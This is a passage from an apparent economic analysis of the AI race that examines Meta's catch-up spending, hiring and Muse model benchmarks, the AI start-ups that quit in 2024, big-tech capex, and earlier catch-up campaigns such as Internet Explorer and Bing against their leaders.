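- Sam Altman said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Bosworth told Meta's employees that only a few senior people had received offers of that size, and not as simple signing bonuses.
- Patel and colleagues put the typical offer for the new team at $200 million over four years, and say that some people at OpenAI turned down a billion dollars.
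- The Wall Street Journal reported an offer of up to $1.5 billion to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. Meta called that description inaccurate.

Even high estimates of researchers' pay are small beside the cost of data centres. By August 2025 Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, according to The Wall Street Journal. If 50 of them each received $200 million over four years, they would cost $2.5 billion a year, or less than 2% of what Meta expects to invest in 2026. They would pay for themselves if they made that investment 2% more useful. xAI has had modest results despite its large supply of chips, which suggests that a good team can make much more difference than that.

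The hiring also made the race more expensive for Meta's rivals. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the loss of staff to a burglary, and OpenAI began revising its pay to keep people. A lab that depends on investors has a harder time matching such offers than Meta, which has advertising profits.

### Departures and a hiring pause

Two researchers whom Meta had hired from OpenAI returned there within about a month, according to reports in August 2025. That month Meta split the new organisation into four groups and paused hiring for its AI teams. Meta described the pause as ordinary planning after rapid growth. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the older AI teams but spared the new group that was building its next models. LeCun announced his departure in November.

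Meta was moving its money rather than saving it, though an outsider who looked only at staff numbers might have concluded that it was giving up. The whole company had 15% fewer employees in the autumn of 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Business Times. But in August 2026 it was still hiring prominent researchers, including Luke Metz, another co-founder of Thinking Machines, MediaPost reported in *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

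The new team took time to produce results, and Meta's next model came a year after Llama 4. Wang faced criticism over his lack of experience, early problems with the research and Meta's internal politics, according to Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with current and former employees.

### Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta was also building two very large data centres for training. One of them, Prometheus in Ohio, has a planned capacity of about one gigawatt and links several sites with a fast network. To finish sooner, Meta put some of the equipment in large tents and did without backup generators. Patel and colleagues say that xAI's speed in Memphis inspired the design. The local grid could not supply enough electricity, so Meta arranged for two gas plants of 200 megawatts each.

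Hyperion, in Louisiana, is larger. In July 2025, Patel and colleagues expected its first phase to provide more than 1.5 gigawatts for computing equipment by the end of 2027. Meta's total AI infrastructure had passed five gigawatts by October 2026, according to *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026).

Meta's capital expenditure rose from $39.2 billion in 2024 to $72.2 billion in 2025. The company forecasts $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, about 3.6 times the 2024 figure.

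Meta planned most of the 2025 increase before it released Llama 4, so most of it was not a reaction to the model. That January, Meta planned to invest $60 billion to $65 billion. It later added only $7 billion to $12 billion, out of a total increase of $33 billion. Construction of Hyperion had begun in late 2024. In the spring of 2025, Meta told investors that most of its capital expenditure supported its existing business.

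The near-doubling in 2026 is better evidence of escalation. Zuckerberg said on Cheeky Pint that Meta committed to it at the end of 2025, when, in his words, "we haven’t seen the models yet". The new lab had released nothing, and Llama 4 was still the company's best public model. If falling behind was going to discourage Meta, it should have done so then. Bosworth said the disappointment instead led Zuckerberg to stop treating AI as one bet among many and make it the foundation of the company.

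### The Muse models

Muse Spark, the first model from the new team, came out on 8 April 2026. It was the first major Meta model in years whose weights the company did not release. It scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general index, behind only Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark*, 2026). Llama 4 Maverick scored 18 on the same index.

Muse Spark was strong at interpreting images but weaker at programming and at long tasks it had to carry out by itself. *Life After Llama* reports that it scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' coding index, compared with 57 for GPT-5.4. These weaknesses made for a poor start for Meta, which wanted to offer personal agents that book tickets or fill in forms for their users. Zuckerberg acknowledged in July that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected.

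Meta then released a new version roughly every month:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Best score at the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | July | 51 | 60 | 9 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August | 54 | 61 | 7 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | 48 | 53 | 5 |
| Muse Wonder | October | 52 | 58 | 6 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | 56 | 58 | 2 |

All scores are from Artificial Analysis. The first two rows rely on OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*, the third on The Code's copy of Artificial Analysis's announcement, and the last two on Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Artificial Analysis made its index harder in September, so Muse Spark 1.3's lower score does not mean it was worse than its predecessor, and score differences from before and after the change are only roughly comparable. On the summer version of the index,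 the original Muse Spark scored 43, so Meta gained 11 points in four months.

The biggest reason for Muse Spark 1.3's improvement was a test of banking tasks, where it scored 52%, up from its predecessor's 35% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The September revision of the index dropped that test. Muse Spark 1.3 still ranked above every model except Anthropic's and OpenAI's, so its high position did not depend on the banking result.

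Meta launched its personal agent, also called Muse, in September. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada used it in the first six weeks. But the agent needs so much computing power that Meta has not yet offered it worldwide, even though the company has more than three billion users.

### Whether Muse Wonder reached the frontier

Meta released Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026. Wang called them "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push* (Griffin, 2026). So far this is Meta's own claim, but scores from Artificial Analysis partly support it, placing Wonder Full level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5.

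Results on individual tests were mixed. Wonder Full scored 57.5 on SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, compared with 46.3 for Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both beat Wonder Full on Terminal-Bench, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*. Meta also reported the highest score on a Personal Superintelligence Index, whose name echoes the company's slogan.

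When Meta released Wonder Full, the model that came close to the top, it offered it only to people with a $50 or $200 monthly subscription to its coding tool. Companies building their own products could buy the ordinary Muse Wonder, which scored six points lower than Opus 5.5 and cost the same per token.

Meta's position soon weakened. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had taken second place on Artificial Analysis' index by 17 November, and Google released another Gemini 4 model the next day. Muse Spark 1.3 had been five points from the top in September. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.3 (Max)* now lists it below the median for comparable models, although the tester may have changed its index again since September.

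Meta's own main release since October, Muse Ember, is a model for running agents cheaply (Deutscher, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse Ember to power cost-efficient AI agents*). A cheaper model would help Meta offer its free assistant in more countries, but it does nothing to close the gap with Anthropic's best model.

### How much of the gap Meta closed

Nobody published a precise figure for Meta's lag in April 2025, but comparing its Maverick model with two OpenAI models gives a rough range. Meta said Maverick was better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released 11 months earlier. OpenAI's o1, which had been available in preview for seven months, was better than Maverick at difficult mathematics and science. The frontier therefore passed Maverick's level seven to 11 months before Meta reached it, a lag at or above the average for Chinese models.

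A year later, Muse Spark was at least two months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For October 2026, Artificial Analysis' scores imply a lag of about six weeks for Muse Wonder and three to five weeks for Wonder Full. The October figures understate how far behind Meta was, because the best score had jumped by five points in September. They also measure how long ago the leaders were at Meta's level, and Meta may need longer than that to reach the leaders' present level.

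So Meta had recovered most of the lost ground by April 2026, before it had spent most of that year's investment.

### What the money bought

A company with no AI lab could also have closed much of the gap by downloading the best open-weight model. These models were about four months behind the frontier in early 2026, so Meta's spending had put it two months ahead of what anyone could get for free. Its lead might be larger on private tests, where open models lag further, but Muse Spark could also do worse on those tests.

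Meta lost this small advantage in August 2026, when Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 57, three points more than Muse Spark 1.2. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has only 27 billion parameters, scored 52 (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). By this measure, Meta's best model sixteen months after Llama 4 was weaker than one anyone could download. Meta regained its lead over the open models in September with Muse Spark 1.3 and extended it with Muse Wonder.

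Better methods probably explain most of Meta's recovery up to Muse Spark. According to VentureBeat, Meta said the model needed less than a tenth as much computing as Maverick for comparable capability. A tenfold saving in a year roughly matches Anson Ho's estimate of progress across the industry, so Meta may only have caught up with methods that other labs already used. The most important of these was reasoning, and DeepSeek had published a working recipe for it before Llama 4 came out.

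Hiring helped Meta apply those methods, but its separate contribution is hard to measure because a researcher from OpenAI brings published ideas, unpublished ones and the judgement to choose between them. The new team's methods also show no sign of being better than everyone else's. In August Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of about 35, compared with 38 for an older and slightly smaller Qwen model. This is only weak evidence, since Glimmer may not have been a priority for the team.

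The evidence that more computing power helped is stronger for Muse Wonder. Meta trained it at Prometheus, and it is larger than the Muse Spark models. On the same version of the index, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48, Muse Wonder 52 and Wonder Full 56. If the extra computing power explains all of the improvement, it added four to eight points, but Meta also improved its training methods in the meantime. Engadget's *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* quotes Zuckerberg crediting both the investment and "very rigorous scientific work".

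Meta can benefit from a good model without winning the race. Bosworth said that the company also rents models from competitors, and that having its own gives it more bargaining power and makes it less dependent on them. In most economic race models, a follower earns little or nothing extra until it catches up, but an AI model that is two months behind already gives Meta an alternative it can use when negotiating with its suppliers. The first steps in catching up are therefore more valuable to Meta, and the last steps less important, than in those race models.

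Bargaining power alone would not justify the cost. Kantrowitz suggested that Apple's deal to use Gemini was worth about $1 billion, while Meta is investing nearly $12 billion a month. Meta wants to give an agent to billions of people, so it would probably need far more computing from a supplier than Apple does. Even so, the investment can pay off only if people's use of the agent earns Meta money. Zuckerberg expects Muse to become highly profitable only over several years.

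## Which labs quit, and whether the spending record contradicts the models

Anyone who picks cases from the headlines will overestimate how often trailing labs spend more. Google, xAI and Meta are easy to find because they kept building data centres and releasing models, while a lab that stops usually publishes a short statement and drops out of the news.

A list drawn up for another purpose gives a less biased picture. One appears in an inquiry by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, into Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes internal documents from a company whose name the CMA removed. These documents mostly mentioned Inflection alongside Adept, Anthropic, Character.AI, Midjourney and Stability. Midjourney and Stability mainly make image generators. Of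 the other four, Inflection, Adept and Character.AI all pulled back from building their own large models between March and August 2024, while Anthropic continued.

Four companies are a tiny sample, and the list includes Inflection because the inquiry was about that company. Still, someone starting from this list would have concluded that trailing labs usually quit.

### Three start-ups that stopped in 2024

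Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 and released a chatbot called Pi in May 2023. The company raised $1.3 billion that year. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of their colleagues.

Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Of this, $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models, and about $30 million was for Inflection giving up any legal claims over the hiring. Hu and Varghese report in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that some investors got back 1.5 times what they invested. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

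Inflection was behind in users, but not obviously far behind in technology. The CMA found its chatbot, Pi, broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy, although one rival pointed out that Inflection had published only some of its own test results. Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by British web visits in February 2024, and its traffic barely grew while traffic to many rivals increased. Microsoft told the regulator that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's model development. Microsoft had an interest in making Inflection look weak, but the CMA also concluded that Inflection was unlikely to become a close competitor.

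After the deal, Inflection turned to business customers and asked its cloud supplier for a partial refund on computing capacity. Its new chief executive, Sean White, told Tech Brew (2025) that if others were building systems with 500,000 chips, "we're not going to go into that race". Inflection still released its own new models.

Adept, which built AI agents for office work, raised $350 million in March 2023. Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* reported on 28 June 2024 that Amazon had hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders. Amazon also licensed Adept's technology. About 20 of roughly 100 employees stayed at Adept, according to GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. Adept said its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models".

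Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented and historical characters, announced on 2 August 2024 that Google would license its language model and that its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, would return to Google. Most of the staff stayed at Character.AI, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*. Huang and Martineau put the price at $2.7 billion in *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning*.

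Character.AI gave a different reason from Adept. Willison (2024) quotes its explanation that "many more pre-trained models are now available", which let it use other companies' models and put more of its own resources into adapting them. In this case, spillovers gave a follower a reason to do less pre-training of its own.

Race models usually assume that a firm gets nothing for quitting, but these deals brought in money. That matters a good deal for a follower whose prospects are only just good enough. In the two-stage race with a prize of 100 and first-stage research that costs 15 a year, the follower stays in, and its position is worth

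(0.5 × 36.4 − 15) / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2.9

An offer of 3, or 3% of the prize, would persuade the follower to leave. A large company that values the follower's researchers at more than that can therefore buy it out, even if the follower would otherwise have kept going. Some of the 2024 exits may have happened more because rich companies wanted researchers than because the start-ups were discouraged.

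The researchers kept working on AI at larger companies. Suleyman took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI, Luan led a team at Amazon, and Shazeer joined Google DeepMind. The exits moved effort from poorer followers to richer ones, so part of the escalation at large companies came from labs that had quit.

### Aleph Alpha, 01.AI and Apple

The German start-up Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build leading language models in 2024 and turned to helping companies and governments use AI. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg in September of that year that a European language model was not enough of a business by itself. In January 2025 Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the Chinese start-up 01.AI, said his company would leave the training of very large models to bigger companies. Some of its researchers moved to a joint laboratory with Alibaba.

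Apple's retreat is harder to explain by a lack of money. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's models on Gemini. Apple said Google's technology offered the most capable foundation.

Apple could have paid for a much larger effort of its own. Its decision not to looks a lot like that of the follower in the race models, which compares the cost of catching up with the gain and decides against it. But as a phone maker, Apple had less to lose from staying behind than most followers, and it didn't leave the field entirely. It still develops AI models that run on its devices.

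### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon are hard to classify as leaders or followers. Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and uses OpenAI's models in many products, but it also develops small and large models of its own. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and also has its own model-building team.

Microsoft and Amazon could each stop building models and still profit if their partners won, so falling behind should discourage them more easily than it discourages Meta, which has no such stake. Yet each hired the leaders of a retreating start-up in 2024. GeekWire wrote at the time that Amazon was trying to counter the perception that it had fallen behind. They probably also wanted their own models because a company that has one can bargain harder with its partner, as Meta does with its suppliers.

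### Spending before and after falling behind

The table compares these companies with the two leading labs. It gives capital expenditure (capex) for the large companies and money raised for the start-ups, which don't publish their capex. Aleph Alpha and 01.AI are missing because there are no comparable figures for them.

| Company | Position | Earlier figure | Later figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
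| OpenAI | Leader in 2022 | | about $1.4 trillion of commitments over eight years | Still at or near the top |
| Anthropic | Follower in 2023, leader in 2026 | $433 million on computing in 2023 | nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Overtook OpenAI in revenue |
| Google | Behind from late 2022 | $31 billion capex in 2022 | $32 billion in 2023, $195–205 billion forecast for 2026 | Led in 2025, then fell back |
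| xAI | Started from nothing in 2023 | none | $88 billion capex in 2026, for all of SpaceX | Came close in 2025, then fell back |
| Meta | Behind from April 2025 | $39 billion capex in 2024 | $72 billion in 2025, $135–145 billion forecast for 2026 | Close to the top in October 2026 |
| Microsoft | Backs OpenAI, own models trail | $35 billion capex in the third quarter of 2025 | $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Still does both |
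| Amazon | Backs Anthropic, own models trail | $36 billion capex in the third quarter of 2025 | $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Still does both |
| Apple | Behind | $9 billion capex in fiscal 2024 | $13 billion in fiscal 2025 | Licensed Gemini in 2026 |
| Inflection | Few users | $1.3 billion raised in 2023 | tried to shed computing capacity | Left the race in March 2024 |
| Adept | Short of money for large models | $350 million raised in 2023 | | Left the race in June 2024 |
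| Character.AI | Small developer | $150 million raised in 2023 | | Turned to others' models in August 2024 |

The 2026 SpaceX figure comes from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times. The article also reports plans to spend $278 billion on the Colossus data centres in 2027. The 2026 figure covers the whole company, and SpaceX rents many of its chips to other labs, so neither figure shows what Grok costs.

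The most surprising row is Google's. Its capex rose only about 2% in the year after ChatGPT appeared, when the company was most alarmed. The large increases came later, when nearly everyone was spending more.

### How much of the increase everyone shared

A fair test of the race models compares a follower's effort with the leader's, so growth that all companies share isn't evidence of escalation. After their first-quarter results, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% on the year before. By October the total was $720 billion to $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

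The midpoint of Meta's forecast is $140 billion, 94% more than it invested in 2025. The other three together plan to invest about 75% more. If Meta only kept pace with them, it would invest about $126 billion. So $54 billion of its planned $68 billion increase matches the others' growth rate, and only $14 billion goes beyond it.

Even this excess depends on the period. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's capex was 80% higher than a year earlier, compared with 84% for the four companies together. Amazon's grew by 118% and Google's by 114%. Microsoft's grew by about 30%, according to the Israeli news site ynet. Between January and October, Meta raised its forecast by 12%, about as much as the group's 14%.

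Meta is also no longer unusual in spending more cash than it brings in. Its outflow of $2.1 billion that quarter was much smaller than Google's $9.1 billion and the $33.5 billion that Finance.ua reports for Amazon.

### Comparing followers with OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta and xAI are chasing OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, Amazon and Microsoft, so the test also needs figures for those two leaders. Both rent most of their computing power, so their capex reflects little of their effort, and their commitments to suppliers are a better measure.

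Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the press reported a smaller target of about $600 billion through 2030. Meta's commitments are about $825 billion. Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations, according to Fitzgerald. These totals cover different periods and purposes, so ranking the companies by them doesn't mean much.

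The difference is clearer when we compare commitments with revenue. OpenAI's $600 billion target is more than eight times its annualised revenue of about $70 billion, and the original $1.4 trillion is 20 times. Meta's third-quarter revenue was $64.6 billion, so its commitments are a little over three times its annualised revenue. On this measure OpenAI, the leader, is taking the larger risk. Race models, however, compare what firms do without adjusting for what they can afford, and Meta's total is still large.

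Anthropic's spending has grown much faster than Meta's. Meta's capex was about 65 times Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in 2023, and about 3.5 times in the third quarter of 2026. This comparison mixes purchases with rent, and it begins before Anthropic led or Meta fell behind, so it can't isolate Meta's reaction to Llama 4. But it shows why Meta can double its budget without trying harder relative to the leader.

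### Why capex measures frontier effort badly

Much of what a large technology company builds has nothing to do with training its best model. Fitzgerald counts $78.7 billion of capex at Amazon for the third quarter, of which the cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%. The other $27.6 billion went to the rest of the company, including its warehouses and delivery network.

The cloud spending is mostly for customers. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud sales rose 39% in a year and Google's rose 103%. Google also sells its AI chips to other companies. A cloud provider with waiting customers has reason to build even if its own models are poor.

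Some of those customers are the leaders. Anthropic uses Amazon's New Carlisle data centre and SpaceX's Colossus 1, so investment that helps a leader appears in the accounts of two followers. Counting it as the followers' effort overstates their effort and understates the leader's.

Meta has no cloud business of that size, so its capex is a better guide to how hard it is racing, though still a poor one. Meta also uses its data centres to choose advertisements, rank posts and run the Muse assistant. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year, so it could later need far fewer chips to serve the same number of users, even if it were racing just as hard.

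Capex can also understate a company's spending. Meta owns 20% of joint ventures that are building data centres in Louisiana and Texas at an expected cost of $41 billion. The other owners' share, about $33 billion, will not appear in Meta's capex, even though Meta plans to lease the sites.

The best measure would be the computing power each lab uses for research and training, plus the pay of the people who direct that work. No company publishes these figures. Estimates for a few models make xAI look much more determined than its 2025 cash spending suggests, since Grok 4 probably took far more computation than GPT-5.

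### Who had the money to continue

Money separates the companies that stayed from those that left better than the size of the gap does:

- Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have large profits from other businesses. The first four greatly increased their investment, and Apple licensed a rival's model.
- Anthropic and xAI had no such profits but found investors who kept paying. Both escalated.
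- Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Aleph Alpha and 01.AI had neither large profits nor a backer willing to pay for a frontier effort year after year. All five stopped or retreated.

This fits the funding version of the two-stage race, in which two followers with the same technology make different decisions because one will run out of money sooner. The size of the technology gap explains the decisions less well, because Inflection quit when its models were comparable to many rivals', while xAI kept spending as a newcomer with little to show.

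But investors also choose labs they expect to do well, so access to capital is partly a result of good prospects. It would also have been hard to predict which labs would quit. Inflection had raised $1.3 billion from investors including Microsoft, and an observer in early 2024 could reasonably have expected it to stay in the race and xAI to quit. Instead, Inflection left two months before xAI raised $6 billion.

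### What the test shows for each case

The start-ups that left and Apple's decision to license Gemini fit the discouragement prediction fairly well. Apple's decision is stronger evidence, since the start-ups may have left because they were bought or ran out of money, rather than because they were discouraged.

Google tells us little, because it was probably not far behind in late 2022 and its later spending served a booming cloud business.

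Meta is a mild exception to the prediction. In April 2025 it was at least seven months behind. It committed to another large increase in spending before its new team had released anything, and it offered researchers extraordinary pay. But its capex grew only a little faster than that of comparable companies, and the leaders' computing budgets grew too.

The clearest exception is xAI, which built Colossus when it had barely entered the race. ε-preemption and the model of Liu and colleagues both rule out such high effort, relative to the leader's, from a lab so far behind. The model of Aghion, Harris and colleagues predicts it if one success can close the gap. The contradiction has since weakened, because SpaceX now rents out much of its computing power to stronger rivals.

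### Why a few cases can't settle it

The expected prize rose quickly while these companies were deciding what to spend. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $81 billion in late November 2026. Every lab could see that customers would pay far more for AI than they had a year earlier.

A small difference in expectations is enough to explain Meta's extra spending growth. In the simple version of the model by Liu and colleagues, a firm's spending rises with the square of what it gains from one more step. Considering each firm separately, a 75% rise in spending requires that gain to rise by 32%, and Meta's 94% rise requires 39%. Meta would need to have become only about 5% more optimistic than the others, a difference too small for anyone to measure.

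The three escalations are also weaker evidence than three in separate industries would be, because the cases are not independent. All of these companies reacted to the same advances in AI, bid for the same researchers and watched each other's plans, and Meta copied some of xAI's building methods. Some of the followers may also quit later. Apple made its agreement with Google more than three years after ChatGPT came out, so Meta could still retreat even though it has continued for nineteen months after Llama 4.

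A fall in the expected prize would be a better test, because all labs should then spend less and, if the discouragement prediction is right, those far behind should cut the most or leave first. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lost about $900 billion of market value in late October 2026, partly because investors doubted the returns on AI, but the companies have not yet reacted as if the prize had shrunk. Fitzgerald expects their combined capex to reach a trillion dollars in 2027.

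## How earlier catch-up campaigns by technology companies ended

Before the AI race, rich companies paid for long catch-up campaigns, most of which have now ended. Six of them meet three criteria: an established company had large profits elsewhere, was clearly behind in a new product, and spent heavily for several years to catch up. Microsoft ran four of these campaigns, for its browser against Netscape's, its search engine Bing against Google's, its phones against Apple's and Google's, and its cloud business Azure against Amazon's. Google ran the other two, for its social network Google+, which competed with Facebook, and for its cloud business.

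The rule leaves out the Fire Phone, which Amazon dropped after about a year, and Meta's Reality Labs, which was trying to create a market rather than catch a leader. In AI, Google and Meta fit the rule, and xAI fit it only after SpaceX bought it.

The selection rule includes only companies that kept spending, so these cases can show how catch-up campaigns end but not how often trailing firms start them. Data on a whole industry are better for measuring how often that happens.

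### Whether trailing firms usually try harder

Economists have often used the disk drive industry to study races because it had many competitors and its progress is easy to measure, chiefly by how much data fits on a given area of disk. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* (Lerner 1997) found that drive makers that trailed the leader innovated more. Lerner controlled for financing constraints, among other things, so the result does not simply reflect which firms had money. The effect was weaker for firms that made drives for their own use and when there were many entrants.

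Lerner's result fits Reinganum's model, in which the replacement effect holds the established firm back. In the same industry between 1981 and 1998, established drive makers adopted new technology later than entrants did, even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to move first. Igami later estimated that their reluctance to eat into their own sales explains at least 51% of the delay.

Neither result is strong evidence about firms that are far behind. A firm one step behind also counts as trailing, and later data on drive densities mainly show that leaders innovated less than the firms right behind them. The pattern also depends on how old the technology is. *Strategic Innovation and Technology Adoption in an Evolving Industry*, which covers 1977 to 1997, finds that small firms sold their innovations themselves in young generations of drives. In mature generations, small firms licensed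 their innovations to others, and the leaders tended to stay ahead.

*Competition Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation* (2023) cites Khanna (1995) and Czarnitzki and Kraft (2004), along with Lerner, for the finding that followers try harder. But Czarnitzki and Kraft's later study with Etro favours established leaders, so the evidence is mixed.

### Internet Explorer against Netscape

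Netscape released Navigator, the first widely popular commercial browser, in December 1994. Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer seven months later. The most detailed account of the contest is the *Findings of Fact* that Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued in 1999 after an antitrust trial. It draws heavily on Microsoft's e-mails and market estimates.

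Microsoft had a lot to lose from Netscape's browser, Navigator. Most programs for personal computers ran only on Windows, which gave people a strong reason to buy it. If developers wrote programs that ran inside Navigator instead, people would need Windows less. Bill Gates warned in a document that Navigator was dominant, with a 70% usage share, and the Justice Department later quoted that document in its case against Microsoft.

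From 1995 onward, Microsoft spent more than $100 million a year developing Internet Explorer and about $30 million a year marketing it. Its browser team grew from five or six developers to more than a thousand by 1999. Microsoft's first browser was clearly worse than Netscape's, but reviewers praised the third version in late 1996. A year later, reviewers were about evenly divided over which company's browser was better.

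Microsoft also made sure that people already had its browser. It gave Internet Explorer away and did not let PC makers remove it from Windows. It paid AOL, then a leading internet provider, a bounty for each subscriber AOL moved to Internet Explorer. Apple made Internet Explorer the default on its computers after Microsoft threatened to stop developing Office for the Mac.

Netscape Navigator's share of browser use fell from over 70% in early 1996 to about 50% in the late summer of 1998, while Internet Explorer's rose from about 5% to about 50%. The court found that the shares would probably not have changed so much if Microsoft hadn't first made its browser about as good as Netscape's, but that quality alone would have won Microsoft far fewer users and won them far more slowly.

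Because the market was growing fast, Microsoft could draw level by winning most of the new users, without persuading many people to switch. AOL believed that Navigator's American users had increased from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998. If Navigator's share of users fell from 80% to 50% over that time, the total rose from about 19 million to 66 million, and Navigator lost its lead despite winning nearly 40% of the new users.

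The court concluded that Microsoft's expensive deals with other companies made sense only as a way to protect Windows, although Microsoft might have developed a free browser anyway. This finding is stronger evidence of a penalty for losing than anything Pichai or Zuckerberg has said in public, because it rests on what Microsoft's managers wrote to each other at the time.

The outcome also resembles Bolton and Scharfstein's model, in which a rich firm hurts a rival by giving its product away. Microsoft used Windows profits to pay for its campaign. Netscape had to stop charging for Navigator and could no longer afford some improvements it might have made. In November 1998, it agreed to sell itself to AOL.

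Microsoft's victory in the browser market did not last. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the ruling that it had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, though not the order to break up the company. Microsoft also eased off once it had no close rival, as leaders do in many race models, and let five years pass between versions 6 and 7 of Internet Explorer. Firefox and Google's Chrome later took most of the browser's users.

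### Bing against Google

Microsoft had offered a search engine since 1998 and renewed its campaign by launching Bing in June 2009. That April, Google had 64.2% of American searches, Yahoo had 20.4% and Microsoft had 8.2%, according to comScore figures in eWeek. Microsoft spent $100 million promoting Bing, according to ABC News' *Bing rings up search gains, dinging Google, Yahoo*.

In 2009 Yahoo agreed to give up its own search engine and take its results from Microsoft's Bing, much as Apple now takes a model from Google. Yahoo had 20% of searches, while Microsoft had only 8%. Microsoft kept going, with profits from Windows and Office to draw on.

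Microsoft's Online Services Division, which ran Bing and the MSN website, lost $13.2 billion in the three years to June 2012, according to Microsoft's *Discussion & Analysis*. That includes a $6.2 billion write-down in 2012, which Microsoft (2012) said related mostly to aQuantive, an advertising company it had bought for $6.3 billion in 2007. The write-down is therefore a poor measure of what Bing cost, but even without it, the division lost about 90 cents for every dollar of revenue.

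By September 2012 Bing's share had nearly doubled to 15.4%, but the gains came largely from Yahoo (Helft, 2012, *Microsoft to Google*). Google's share of American searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020, by the count the judge used in *United States v. Google* (2024), an antitrust ruling against Google. By the same count, Bing had about 6% in 2020 and had never had more than 12%.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the court that Microsoft had invested nearly $100 billion in search over two decades. That figure doesn't subtract what Bing earned. Nadella was also testifying against Google, Microsoft's main rival in search, so he had some reason to make catching up look hard.

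Google's lead in users helped it stay ahead, and Bing could not easily make up for that lead by adding engineers. A search engine improves with data on what people type and which results they click, and Google collects as much of this data in 13 months as Bing does in more than 17 years. In a sample of 3.7 million different search phrases, 93% had appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing.

Distribution was also harder to get for Bing than it had been for the browser. Bing is the default in Edge, Microsoft's current browser, and gets about 80% of the searches there. But most Windows users download Chrome or reach Google another way, so Google still gets 80% of searches on Windows. The judge noted that defaults have less effect when people know of a product they prefer.

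Microsoft had to pay for a place on phones. Apple expected about $40 billion over five years if it kept Google as its default search engine, and Microsoft offered $20 billion, according to a discussion of the ruling by AEI, a Washington think tank. Apple assumed in its analysis that Microsoft would at first give it all of Bing's revenue from these searches. Google could offer more because it earned more from each customer, much as the monopolist outbids the newcomer in Gilbert and Newbery's model.

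Microsoft said in 2015 that Bing, the second-place search engine, had become profitable, and the company's search and news advertising earned $11.6 billion in 2022. But Microsoft could not have matched Google's spending on search with that income alone. In 2020, Google spent $19.5 billion on running its search engine and search advertising, while Bing's advertising revenue was $7.7 billion.

### Windows Phone and Google+

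Apple released the iPhone in 2007, and the first Android phone followed in 2008. Microsoft had sold software for earlier smartphones, but it didn't launch Windows Phone until late 2010. About 4% of the smartphones sold worldwide that year ran Microsoft's software. Developers wrote apps for the systems with the most users, and people chose phones with the most apps, so Microsoft had trouble attracting either group.

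Microsoft paid Nokia to adopt Windows Phone from 2011, and in April 2014 it completed its purchase of Nokia's phone business, a deal announced at about $7.2 billion. In the quarter to June 2015, Microsoft sold 8.4 million Lumia smartphones, over 10% more than a year earlier. But phone revenue fell by 38%, and the phones brought in less than they cost to make, according to AnandTech's *Microsoft Reports FY 2015 And Q4 Results*.

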